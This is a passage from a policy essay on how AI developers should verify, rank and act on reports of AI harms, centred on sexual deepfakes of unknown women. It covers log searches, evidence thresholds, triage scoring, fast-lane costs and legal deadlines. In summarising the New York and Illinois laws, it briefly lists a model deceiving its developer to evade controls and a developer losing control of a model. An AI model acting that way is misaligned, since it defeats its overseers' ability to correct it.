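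The Oversight Board asked for less in 2026. It said that if context shows a post is an AI-generated sexual impersonation of a real person, Meta should at least accept that context as a signal of non-consent. Without such context, Meta could still conclude that the woman in the post was fictional if the person posting had disclosed the use of AI.

The second remedy was to let users designate trusted friends or relatives who could report intimate images on their behalf. This might not have helped the woman in the video, because she had closed her account and would have had no settings where she could name someone. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to accept reports from any account holder who recognises a person without an account.

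The Board also asked Meta to add a separate category for AI-generated sexual impersonation to its ordinary reporting forms. At the time, only residents of Texas and Florida could use a special Meta form with an option for intimate deepfakes. This third remedy looks the easiest to implement, and it addresses a failure that certainly occurred in this case. If the two users had been able to choose "AI impersonation", Meta would have received the claim it later said was missing.

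Meta worries that strangers will make false claims about pictures that adults have willingly shared. A former husband could easily report a woman's own pictures to punish her for posting them, or relatives could do so because they disapprove. Meta says it can't reliably check whether someone who claims to speak for the person in a picture has her permission. In 2024 the Board also considered having Meta presume that all intimate imagery is non-consensual, but rejected the idea because it would take down too many legitimate posts.

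By 22 September 2026 Meta was "assessing feasibility" of all three recommendations, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026). That label is too favorable for the first, which Meta also said was not operationally feasible. Meta argued that people sometimes share AI pictures of themselves, and that removing these would be disproportionate when it could restrict them to adults.

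That example does not quite count against the Board's proposal, because a woman who posts an AI picture of herself is not impersonating anyone. A better objection for Meta would be that reviewers cannot recognise an impersonation unless they already know that the woman is real and did not make or approve the picture, which the signal is supposed to help establish. The new signal would therefore do little unless Meta also accepted information from people who know her.

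Meta's fear of false claims is a reason not to remove a picture just because a stranger asks, but a much weaker reason to leave the report unread. A reviewer who reads it can look at the account that posted the video, search for the original photograph or try to contact the woman. WITNESS asked for human review of every report of AI sexual impersonation. This would be expensive, but it would not require Meta to believe any of the reports.

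Meta also pointed to StopNCII.org, a service whose development it supported. Adults can use it to create a fingerprint of an intimate image themselves, and participating platforms then look for matches. This gives an unknown woman some of the protection that press coverage brought the American public figure. But she needs a copy of the image, and the service can't find pictures she doesn't know about.

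### What an AI developer can check for itself

An AI developer often has evidence that a platform lacks. Instagram knows which account posted a video but may not know how it was made. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers may have a log of who requested a picture, what they typed and which photograph they uploaded. If the nurse's former partner uploaded a picture of her in uniform and asked the model to undress her, the log would be better evidence of what he did than a newspaper article.

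The nurse does not know his account name or what he typed, so the developer needs a way to search without them. It could store a fingerprint of every image its model produces, linked to the request. She would submit her copy of the picture, and software would look for a match. If it found one, a reviewer could see the request, the time and the model version. The developer would not have to tell her whose account it was.

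Content credentials, records of an image's origin attached to the file, could help when she doesn't know which company's product made the image. They are easy to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to use them at scale. Meta said that when the Instagram clip went up, it was not yet detecting them at scale in videos.

Other kinds of harm call for different checks. To check a claim like Senator Blackburn's, staff can ask the model the same question and open the links in its answer. A person in Allan Brooks's position can let the developer read the conversation. Screenshots of a chatbot's answers are easy to fake, so staff can also use logs to catch false reports.

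If there is no log, staff can try to reproduce the output. This can show that the model is able to make such a picture, but not that it made the one reported. That may be enough for a general fix, because a developer that finds its model will undress people in ordinary photographs can correct the fault without deciding whether the nurse's picture came from its product. Staff should not test with her photograph, since success would create another abusive image of her. They can use pictures of fictional people, as Li and colleagues did in their study of X.

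People who report harm will still need help to describe it. A chatbot tested in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) asks a survivor of image-based abuse what happened, summarises her answers for her to confirm and drafts a formal report. In one example, it recorded the date she found the pictures, the contact who had shared them and her request for their removal. But it also entered her suspicion about a former partner as the location of the incident, so someone should check the draft. A tool like this can make an unknown person's account as orderly as a lawyer's, whether or not it is true.

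### When logs and tests are not enough

Searching logs intrudes on the privacy of users who may have done nothing wrong. A search for one picture's fingerprint is much narrower than reading everything a named user has typed. Developers should start with the picture or the disputed answer, let only a few trained staff open the matching record, and note who opens it. The Board considered a feature that would recognise faces and flag possible misuse, but rejected it because of the risks of surveillance and bias. Searching users' pictures for the nurse's face would carry the same risks.

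The developer may also have no record to check. Users delete chats, and companies that promise to erase data after a set period have to do so. Where the law allows, a developer can preserve any matching record as soon as a report arrives, but it can't recover what it has already erased. Some business customers run a developer's model inside their own products and hold the only detailed logs. In all these cases, an empty search means the developer doesn't know what happened, and staff should record that instead of marking the report as false.

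Logs are least useful for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer never sees the requests. The developer can test the original model, but not a private version that someone has trained further on photographs of one woman. Such versions are a large part of the problem. WITNESS cites an Oxford Internet Institute study, which found that 96% of deepfake models available for public download target identifiable women.

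Even on the developer's own servers, a model can give different answers to the same request. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts on average, a reviewer who tries ten times has an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of 10) of missing it, and needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software can easily run this many tests, but they have to use the same version of the model and, as far as possible, the same earlier conversation, because weeks of talking to a chatbot may have brought out behaviour that a new chat will never show.

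A log that confirms the harm may help someone sue, which gives staff a reason to overlook it. A second team should therefore recheck some of the cases in which staff found nothing.

### Matching the evidence to the cost of a mistake

A developer doesn't need the same certainty to read a report as it does to close someone's account. The right standard depends on what happens if the report is true and the developer does nothing, and on what happens if it is false and the developer acts. Let *H* be the harm that an action would prevent if the report is true, and *C* the harm it would do if the report is false. The developer should act when the probability that the report is true is greater than

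C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that hiding an abusive picture for a day would prevent 10 units of harm, and that hiding a legitimate one for a day would cause 1 unit. The developer should hide the picture if the chance that the report is true is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Suspending an account might also prevent 10 units of harm but cause 30 if the user is innocent, so the threshold would be 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. These numbers are invented, and no company can measure harm this exactly. But the threshold depends on how much harm the action would prevent or cause, not on how well known the reporter is, so the same report can justify hiding a picture without justifying suspending an account.

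A developer could turn this into a procedure with five levels:

| Action | Cost if the report is false | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person read the report | A few minutes of staff time | A plausible account of serious harm, from anyone |
| Preserve records, search for a match and run tests | More staff time and some loss of privacy | A copy of the output, a link or a detailed description |
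| Hide or block one output for a short time | Someone temporarily loses legitimate content | A report from the person harmed or someone she has designated, or a stranger's report with some support |
| Block an output permanently and add it to a matching bank | Every copy disappears, including legitimate ones | Agreement between two reviewers, with a new review if appeals succeed |
| Suspend a user's account | The user may lose work or income | A log or similarly strong evidence, and a chance for the user to reply, in advance unless waiting would be dangerous |

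The nurse could reach the third level with her own report and a copy of the picture. She would not need a journalist, a police officer or the name of the model. The actor would need the same evidence. Staff can use facts from a newspaper's investigation, but they should also accept the same kinds of facts from someone whose case no newspaper has investigated.

Before adopting a list of acceptable evidence, the developer should ask how an unknown person with no lawyer would satisfy each item. If they could do so only by getting a journalist or an official interested, the list needs an alternative to that item. A log search will often work, as will a statement from a friend explaining how she recognised the person in the picture.

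If a report lacks enough evidence, staff should tell the reporter what is missing and give her time to send it before closing the case. They should also mark unread reports as unread, so that nobody later mistakes them for rejected ones.

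## Ranking reports by harm instead of attention

Even after setting aside false reports and asking for missing evidence, a developer may have more credible reports than its staff can handle that day, so it needs a rule for ordering them. Some people think the rule should take fame into account, and several of their reasons are good.

### The case for letting prominence count

Suppose someone uses an AI video generator to fake a well-known candidate's confession to child abuse ten days before an election. Millions of people watch the video within hours, and strangers post the candidate's home address. Reporters work out which safeguard failed, and users start asking whether they can trust the developer. The same morning, the developer receives the nurse's report about a fake nude picture that 40 colleagues have seen. Most people would probably help the candidate first.

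Fame is also easy to spot. Estimating how far a video will spread or how likely an attack is takes time, and a reviewer may have only a few minutes for each report. If famous people's cases tend to be worse in these respects, putting them first will often be right and takes almost no time.

But each reason for helping the candidate first concerns a harm that often accompanies fame, not fame itself, and staff can usually look for that harm directly. Once they have estimated the spread of the video and the danger of violence, adding points for fame would count both twice.

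A large audience can increase harm in two ways. Viewers may be hurt themselves, for example if they follow bad medical advice from a fake video of a famous doctor, and staff can count them as further people at risk. The harm to the person shown can also be worse, and staff can include this when they judge severity. However, severity doesn't rise in proportion to the number of viewers. A fake picture seen by 40 colleagues may hurt the nurse more than one seen by a million strangers hurts an actor whose fans assume it is fake. Staff can also consider the audience of whoever spreads the material. Neymar's post was far more damaging to the woman in it because he had 100 million followers, however few she had herself.

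Some well-known people do face a higher risk of violence, and a false accusation can increase it. Staff should check every report for signs of this risk, such as direct threats, a published home address and earlier attempts to find the person. They will find these signs in the cases of some politicians, but also of women whose former partners have threatened them. A senior politician may have police protection and the nurse probably doesn't, so the same threat could put the nurse in more danger.

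False claims about a candidate can mislead voters, and a correction after election day comes too late. Staff can estimate how many voters a claim will reach and how many days remain before the vote. They can apply the same test to a chatbot that gives people the wrong polling date, even though nobody famous is involved. The harm to a single misled voter is hard to measure, so a developer could treat damage to an election as one harm and fix its severity in advance. Choosing that severity would be a political judgement, so the developer should publish it.

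Press attention is useful when it adds facts. A reporter may have interviewed victims or tested the product, which can make a report more credible or show that more people are at risk. The amount of coverage is a much poorer guide. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two records of self-driving car accidents, one from the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, and one from California, which requires companies to report collisions. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Press counts therefore accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Allowing for publication delays raised the correlation to at most 0.199.

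Reporters may still have chosen the right accidents to cover, since many collisions are too minor to be news. But a burst of headlines is weak evidence that a fault is becoming more common. Abraham and colleagues also found that a person who read the articles could pick out important changes, such as the company Cruise starting and then ending its service in California.

The press also misses some kinds of harm and finds others late. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents and may underrepresent less spectacular ones, such as harm from using AI in an unsuitable setting. Microsoft warned in April 2026 that organisations without suitable monitoring may first hear of an AI incident from social media or customer complaints, and that neither gives early enough warning.

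The last argument is that neglecting a famous victim can destroy trust in the company. If people conclude that reporting is pointless, they may stop, and more harm will go unnoticed. A developer could look for this in surveys or a falling number of reports. But people may also stop reporting if they learn that celebrities go first, so it's unclear whether this argument supports giving them priority. Unlike a drop in reporting, lost customers, a lower share price and an angry regulator mainly hurt the company.

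A company may reasonably answer a journalist's call the same day to protect its reputation, but it should not describe that as protecting victims. If an executive moves a case up the queue for the company's sake, staff should record that reason, the executive's name and the number of hours the case took. Otherwise the company's interests can become part of how it defines severity, as they did in Meta's cross-check tags.

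### What existing rules offer

Other fields already have rules for deciding which harms or dangers to deal with first. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every company, though they are not legally binding in themselves. Under Principle 14, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, scope and "irremediable character". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official United Nations guide, defines scale as the gravity of the harm, scope as the number of people affected, and irremediability as the limits on restoring those people to a situation equivalent to their earlier one. A harm can be severe on any one of these grounds.

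Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. If the company is slow to act, they may have to move away to find other work, which makes it harder to reinstate them. An AI developer can apply the same test. A fake picture that has reached one group chat may still be containable, but a week later it may be too late. A wrong birthplace in a chatbot's answer will usually be as easy to correct next month as today.

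The principles also separate risks to people from risks to the company. A company may include human rights in its ordinary risk management only if it looks beyond the risks to itself. The guide calls the rights most at risk "salient", which is almost the opposite of salience in the sense of public attention. However, the principles were not written for a queue of thousands of reports a day, and they offer no way to compare a grave harm to one person with a moderate harm to a hundred.

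Software security has a more mechanical rule. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for choosing which software flaws to fix first. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses a version with four questions:

- Are attackers already using the flaw, or is a method of attack public?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control of the software?
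- How much would it disrupt essential work or harm the public?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes, from tracking the flaw to acting as soon as possible. For example, a flaw might allow an automated attack and total control, with medium wider consequences. CISA only tracks such a flaw if there is no sign of an attack, watches it more closely once a method of attack is public, and calls for immediate action by senior managers once attackers are using it. The tree's recommendation thus changes with new evidence, and no one has to decide whether a flaw deserves 7.4 points or 7.6. *Blueprint Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guidance* makes a similar case for the tree, noting that an older numerical scoring system gives no clear guidance on what to do with a score.

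A direct copy of the tree would work badly for the nurse. CISA counts psychological harm only if it is widespread and serious enough to require counselling or therapy, and never places it in the highest category, "irreversible", which does include the destabilisation of an election. CISA's questions also have no "unknown" answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption from past events, which requires reliable records. An AI developer whose records omit most little-known victims could make assumptions that are far too optimistic.

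Hospital emergency departments have the most experience of ranking people in urgent need. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the index, which has five levels. The nurse first assigns level 1 to patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, then level 2 to others at high risk. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many resources, such as tests or treatments, the patient will need. A training guide from TTUHSC, a Texas health sciences university, lists several resources as level 3, one as level 4 and none as level 5. Dangerous vital signs can still show that a patient who seemed stable is unstable.

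The handbook also shows why such ratings shouldn't be trusted too much. Studies have found that staff choose the right level only 59% of the time. In crowded departments, nurses have tended to rate patients partly by how many beds were free. The Emergency Nurses Association removed two questions from the 2023 edition so that nurses would judge the patient's condition and not the hospital's capacity. Some practice cases in the previous edition had also reinforced bias. An overworked team at an AI company could similarly rate a report as mild because nobody has time for it. Staff should rate the harm before considering how much work they can do.

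*Allocating limited health care resources*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, bases priority on factors such as urgency and likely benefit, and excludes "social worth" and other non-medical characteristics. When patients differ substantially, those whom treatment can save from early death or an extremely poor outcome come first. The AMA also expects institutions to explain the policy to people who do not get the scarce treatment. A developer can likewise explain how it prioritizes reports without publishing details that would help someone write a convincing false one.

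### Proposals for AI incidents from 2026

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Their threshold is therefore much higher than a developer should use for a single report, but developers can adapt parts of the method.

One part of Gomez and colleagues' proposal is a short list of events that are escalated immediately, without an assessment of severity. These are an AI system helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer losing control of a system. Gomez and colleagues modelled this on the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. Waiting for proof of harm would leave no time to prevent it.

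Ranking by harm also involves grouping small incidents that share a cause. Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. They write that a single image might reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but that all the images together reach level 4 or 5. However, the same paper says the incident did not reach level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical definitions. It reached level 3 in several categories, but the researchers had no method for combining them. Distress and loss of dignity did not fit the definitions well.

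If a severity scale measures deaths and financial losses in detail but has no clear place for sexual humiliation, staff will underrate the nurse's case even if they follow the instructions perfectly. Gomez and colleagues warn that rating different kinds of harm on one scale involves value judgements and tends to favour harms that are easy to count. They tested their criteria on ten incidents, and other assessors might have rated some of them differently.

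They also want severity ratings to reflect vulnerability, because a chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. But Gomez and Machado acknowledge in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that nobody has yet found a practical way to do this.

Abraham and colleagues ask policymakers to support automated tools that flag overrepresented incidents, such as "viral but low-severity cases". They don't specify how such a tool should work, but a developer could build a simple one. After staff have ranked the reports, a separate team would compare each report's place in the queue with the attention it is getting. The team would flag any case with many headlines and a low harm score, so that nobody moves it up without a reason. The communications team could then deal with the publicity.

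The same comparison can find the opposite cases, reports with a high score and no attention. A developer should probably worry more about these, because nobody is likely to remind staff about them.

### What staff should consider and what they should not see

These rules suggest five criteria for ranking harm reports. None of them requires staff to know whether the victim is famous.

| Criterion | What staff estimate | Possible evidence |
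|---|---|---|
| Severity per person | How bad the harm is for each person affected and how hard it is to undo | The victim's account, injuries, lost work, threats |
| Further people at risk | How many others are likely to suffer the same harm | Similar reports, tests of the model, the spread of an image |
| Probability that the report is true | How likely it is that the harm is real and the developer's system had a part in it | Logs, a copy of the output, a successful test |
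| Avoidable harm | How much of the harm prompt action would prevent | Whether copies are still spreading, how soon a fix could work |
| Ability to protect oneself | Whether the victim can get help in another way | Age, a mental health crisis, access to a lawyer |

The fourth criterion can put a terrible case below a less serious one. If a picture has already spread widely and the developer can do nothing more, rushing that report helps nobody, though the victim still deserves an answer. Staff should be careful about concluding that nothing more can be done, because blocking new versions or preserving evidence may still help.

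The fifth criterion is the hardest to apply fairly. Being a child or in a crisis often makes the harm worse, so staff may already have counted it under severity. It's safer to apply this criterion at the end, by moving a report up one step if the victim has no other realistic source of help. Fame shouldn't count against a victim, because even an actor with good lawyers may depend entirely on the developer to change its model.

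Staff who rank the reports should not see:

- **The victim's follower count.** If an audience increases the harm, the estimate of people at risk or the severity rating already reflects it.
- **Press enquiries.** A colleague can add any new facts from a journalist to the evidence without mentioning the journalist.
- **Customer value.** A large contract does not make an injury worse.
- **Who forwarded the report.** Information from a senator or an investor can be useful, but the sender's position is not evidence of harm.

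One person could examine the evidence and enter the ratings, and software could then sort the reports using only those ratings. That person will sometimes recognise a famous face, so the method can't remove all bias. For close or important decisions, a second person could rate a written summary that leaves out names and occupations. This takes extra time, and even a summary may reveal who the victim is. The developer will still have to test whether the ratings are fair.

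People who speak for a victim should not rank the reports either. *Opinion 2.03*, an earlier statement of American medical ethics, says that a treating physician must remain the patient's advocate and therefore should not make allocation decisions. A manager responsible for an important customer, or a support worker who has spent a week helping one person, is in a similar position. They can add facts to the report, but somebody else should rank it.

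Any report suggesting that someone may soon die or suffer a serious injury should skip the scoring and go straight to a trained person. For example, a relative may write that a user has stopped taking insulin on a chatbot's advice and is now confused. Staff need to find out whether someone can reach the user and what emergency help is available, rather than spend ten minutes estimating how many other users might do the same. Some of these alarms will be false, but checking a false alarm does much less harm than missing a real one.

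### A worked example

For other reports, a developer could calculate a score from the first four criteria:

score = severity × people × probability × avoidable share

Severity here runs from 0 to 100. "People" includes the victim and anyone else likely to suffer the same harm. The avoidable share is the part of the harm that prompt action would prevent. Multiplying the four numbers gives an estimate of how much harm the developer can expect to prevent by acting now. All the ratings below are invented.

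| Report | Severity | People | Probability | Avoidable share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false but mild biography of a singer | 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| A sexual deepfake of an unknown woman | 60 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 28.8 |
| A chatbot telling users to stop their medication | 70 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 84 |

The singer's report is almost certainly true, because anyone can look up the facts, but it involves little harm. The deepfake does serious and lasting damage to one woman, and quick action could still prevent more than half of it. The medication report describes a possible pattern and does not identify anyone in immediate danger. It may be wrong, and a fix would come too late for many users, but it scores highest because 20 people could be seriously hurt.

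The order of the top two reports depends heavily on a guess about how many people are at risk. If staff estimate five users instead of 20, the chatbot's score falls from 84 to 21, and the deepfake comes first. The two reports change places at about seven people, and a single report will seldom contain enough information to distinguish seven from 20. The singer's last place is much more secure, because her report would score only 5 even if it were certainly true and the developer could prevent all the harm.

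Staff can also end up favouring famous people through the number of people they count as harmed. Suppose someone counts the singer's three million fans as harmed by the false biography, each with a severity of 0.01. The score becomes 14,250, far above the other two reports. The developer should therefore set a minimum severity and count only people who would suffer at least that much. This minimum is partly a moral judgement, because it means that no number of slight annoyances can outweigh one ruined life. That may be a mistake, but for triage it seems a better one to risk than letting slight annoyances outweigh a ruined life.

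Grouping reports also changes the result. If ten users independently report the same medication advice, staff might raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, and the score for the shared fault would be 252. If staff scored each report separately, with one person at risk and a probability of 0.3, each would score only 4.2, and all ten could wait behind the deepfake.

#### The objection to multiplying rough ratings

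Severity ratings are rough judgements, since staff have no instrument for measuring humiliation. A severity of 60 does not mean exactly 12 times as much suffering as a severity of 5, but multiplying the ratings treats it that way. Multiplication also compounds errors. If each of the four ratings is twice as high as it should be, the score is 16 times too high.

Errors will often partly cancel out, but not reliably enough to settle close cases. Suppose each rating is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then there is about a 71% chance that the chatbot report should come before the deepfake, and about a 90% chance that the deepfake should come before the singer's biography. Real errors may be worse, because a reviewer who finds a story upsetting may raise several ratings at once.

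A low probability can also push a report of severe harm down the ranking. If staff put the chance that the medication report is true at 5%, its score drops to 14, below the deepfake's. The United Nations guide warns that low probability alone cannot justify giving less priority to reducing the risk of a severe harm. The warning is about the chance that a harm will occur, but it is also relevant to the chance that a report is true. Staff should quickly check a doubtful report of a grave and irreversible harm before letting it wait. The check may take only a few minutes, and it will give them evidence to replace their guess about whether the report is true.

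Adding the ratings instead would avoid the compounding. *CaseLinker* (2026), a tool for analysing reports of internet crimes against children, uses a weighted sum. It gives severity a weight of 35%, the number of victims 30%, the type of case 25% and other factors less. The weights add up to 125%, but this does not affect the order because the software rescales the results to between 5 and 10. A sum can be sensible when each factor is a separate sign of danger.

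It works less well for harm reports because a high rating on one criterion can make up for a rating near zero on another. Suppose a developer converts the four ratings in the example to a scale from 0 to 1, with 20 people as the maximum, and averages them. The singer's biography gets 0.39, the deepfake 0.51 and the chatbot 0.55. The order is the same, but the biography's score is now 70% of the chatbot's instead of 3%, mostly because its harm is easy to prove, which doesn't make that harm any less trivial.

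A better method keeps the multiplication but uses it only to sort reports into wide bands, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and above 100. The deepfake and the chatbot would share a band, and the singer would be in the one below. No real precision is lost, because the ratings were never precise enough for finer distinctions. Reports scoring 9.9 and 10.1 would still fall in different bands, so staff should take a second look at cases near a boundary.

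Within a band, the developer needs another way to choose. Handling reports in order of arrival favours people who can pay someone to find the harm early. *AMA's Access and health equity during a pandemic* suggests an objective mechanism, such as a lottery, when patients' medical needs are not clearly different. A developer could draw reports at random from within a band, with better odds for those that have waited a long time. Victims may find a lottery callous, but a publicist could not influence the draw.

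Handling time also matters. Correcting the singer's biography might take five minutes, while handling the deepfake might take two hours. Per hour of work, the correction would prevent about twice as much harm, and it would delay the woman's case by only five minutes. But a hundred corrections would delay it by more than eight hours. Under the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse considers resources only after checking for immediate danger and high risk. A developer could likewise use handling time only to order the less serious reports, or give quick corrections to a small separate team.

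### What a fast lane costs everyone else

A company may still decide, for its own benefit, to guarantee prominent people a quick review. How much this hurts other people depends mainly on how much staff time those reviews take.

Suppose that reports arrive at random, that prominent and ordinary cases take equally long on average, and that the team has enough capacity to keep up. Staff finish any case they have started, then take the next one from the fast lane if there is one. Let *r* be the share of the team's capacity that the fast lane uses. An ordinary report still has to wait for all the work that was in the queue when it arrived. It must now also wait for any prominent cases that arrive later, and these use a share *r* of its waiting time. If the mean wait was *W₀* without the fast lane and is *W* with it, then

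W = W₀ + rW, which gives W = W₀ ÷ (1 − r)

Everyone else's mean wait therefore grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is 1.05 when r is 5% of capacity and 1.67 when it is 40%. The table applies this to a team that is busy 90% of the time and whose mean wait was originally ten hours.

| Capacity used by the fast lane | Mean wait for ordinary reports | Mean wait in the fast lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
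| 10% | 11.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 20% | 12.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 40% | 16.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

At 5%, a few people save almost nine hours each and everyone else waits about half an hour longer. This counts in favour of a small fast lane, especially if it catches a dangerous case early. But these are averages, and an extra half hour may do a lot of harm to someone whose picture is spreading, even though it does little to someone whose birthplace is misstated.

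An overloaded team never reviews some reports. Suppose 130 reports arrive each day, and staff choose 100 at random to review and drop the rest. Each report has a 77% chance of review. If the company guarantees review for 20 prominent cases, 80 places remain for the other 110 reports, and their chance falls to 73%. No individual would notice a drop of four percentage points, but over a year staff would leave about 1,700 more ordinary reports unread.

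If each prominent case takes twice the usual amount of work, the 20 cases use 40 places, and everyone else's chance of review falls to 55%. At five times the usual amount, they use all 100 places and nobody else gets a review. This could happen without many more famous complainants, if lawyers keep writing, executives ask for updates and several departments approve each reply.

A small fast lane therefore delays other people's reports only a little, while one that grows or needs a lot of work per case can delay them a great deal. A company that wants a fast lane should limit it by staff hours instead of the number of cases, and move any work above the limit to the ordinary queue. It should also watch who can add people to the lane, so that it doesn't grow as Meta's cross-check lists did.

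The same arithmetic applies to a fast lane for people in imminent danger, which should get any reserved time first. If false alarms begin to fill the lane, the developer should improve the first check or hire more people, because a fixed limit on cases could leave someone in danger waiting. A prominent person's case can also use the lane if their life is at risk.

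## Acting on a report: deadlines, temporary protection and the scope of the fix

When the nurse's report reaches the front of the queue, the developer may be able to block one picture within minutes, but stopping its model from making similar ones could take weeks. Laws in several countries now set a deadline for removing the picture, but seldom for fixing the model.

### Legal deadlines in December 2026

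Some laws require a company to remove content, and others require it to notify a government, which it can do on time without helping the victim.

| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline | Does one person's complaint qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms for user-generated content | Remove within 48 hours of receiving a valid request | Yes, for intimate images |
| UK Online Safety Act, as amended in 2026 | Platforms and search services | Remove within 48 hours of receiving a report | Yes, for intimate images |
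| India's IT rules, as amended in 2026 | Online platforms | Remove within two hours of some personal complaints and three hours of an official order | Yes, mainly for intimate images and impersonation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Notify without undue delay | Sometimes, if the harm is serious |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Notify within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Almost never |
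| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Notify within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Almost never |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Notify within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | Almost never |

The American removal rule requires little of the victim. Under the text in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), the nurse has to send a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement that she did not consent to its publication, and her contact details. She doesn't need a lawyer or a police record, and she can authorise someone else to send the request. The platform must then remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies".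 Failing to do so can cost it $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The FTC, which enforces the rule, has urged platforms to accept removal requests from people without accounts, according to the National Law Review. That would help someone like the woman in the Instagram video, who had closed her account. The FTC also suggests giving each request a report number and sending the victim status updates (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). Anyone can complain to the FTC about a platform that offers no way to request removal (FTC, 2026).

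The Act covers services that primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content". X fits that description, but an image generator that shows its output only to the person who asked for it probably doesn't. The nurse's report can therefore trigger a 48-hour deadline for the site where her former partner posted the picture, but probably not for the company whose model made it.

Britain's rule took effect on 29 June 2026 and also covers copies that are "substantially the same", so cropping a picture should not evade it. The company can refuse if it thinks the picture is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the report does not come from the person shown or her representative. The duty is to run proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline (UK government, *Delegated powers memorandum*, 2026), so one late removal is not automatically a breach.

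According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the British law doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites, and it doesn't generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service and have to keep reported images out of its results. Ministers can extend the law to other AI services.

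India has the shortest deadlines. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had two to three hours to remove content that they previously had 24 to 36 hours to remove, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that the three-hour limit applies to content that the authorities want removed. The two-hour limit covers complaints from people about intimate or impersonating images of themselves. Officials can therefore trigger a short deadline for many more kinds of unlawful content than ordinary people can.

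### Duties to notify a government

The three American state laws on frontier AI, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, were written for disasters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
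- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. One victim is enough if the cause is stolen weights or a loss of control. But the nurse's picture fits none of the four, and neither, probably, does a chatbot conversation that ends in a suicide. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses a very similar definition. Developers in Illinois report to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

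Members of the public can report critical incidents too, but with less assurance that anyone will read what they send. California's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, according to the text published by the legal research service CounselStack. New York's law uses the same two verbs. It also requires developers to publish a way to contact them, but sets no deadline for a reply and gives victims no right to sue under it.

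The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering individuals. Its definition of a serious incident includes one person's death, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Those that have signed the code of practice have agreed to fixed deadlines, such as ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. A separate reporting duty will apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Under the duty already in force, a report like Allan Brooks's could oblige a developer to notify the AI Office, but would not oblige it to answer Brooks.

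The laws also differ in when the deadline starts, which can matter more than the number of hours allowed. The American and British removal deadlines run from when the company receives a request, so the company can't delay them by leaving the request unread. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's from when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to believe so. Under these two laws, a developer that is slow to read its reports may delay its own deadline. Because well-known people's complaints are more likely to be read early, a discovery rule can also start the deadline sooner for them. A developer should count its internal targets from receipt.

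### Protection while staff investigate

Even a 48-hour limit can be too long. Suppose the number of people who view a fake picture each hour halves every six hours. If the company hides the picture after *t* hours, it prevents a fraction 2^(−t/6) of all views, which is about 0.4% at 48 hours. If hourly views halve every week instead, the company has much longer to prevent the same share.

| Company hides the picture after | Share of views prevented, fast spread | Share of views prevented, slow spread |
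|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | Over 99% |
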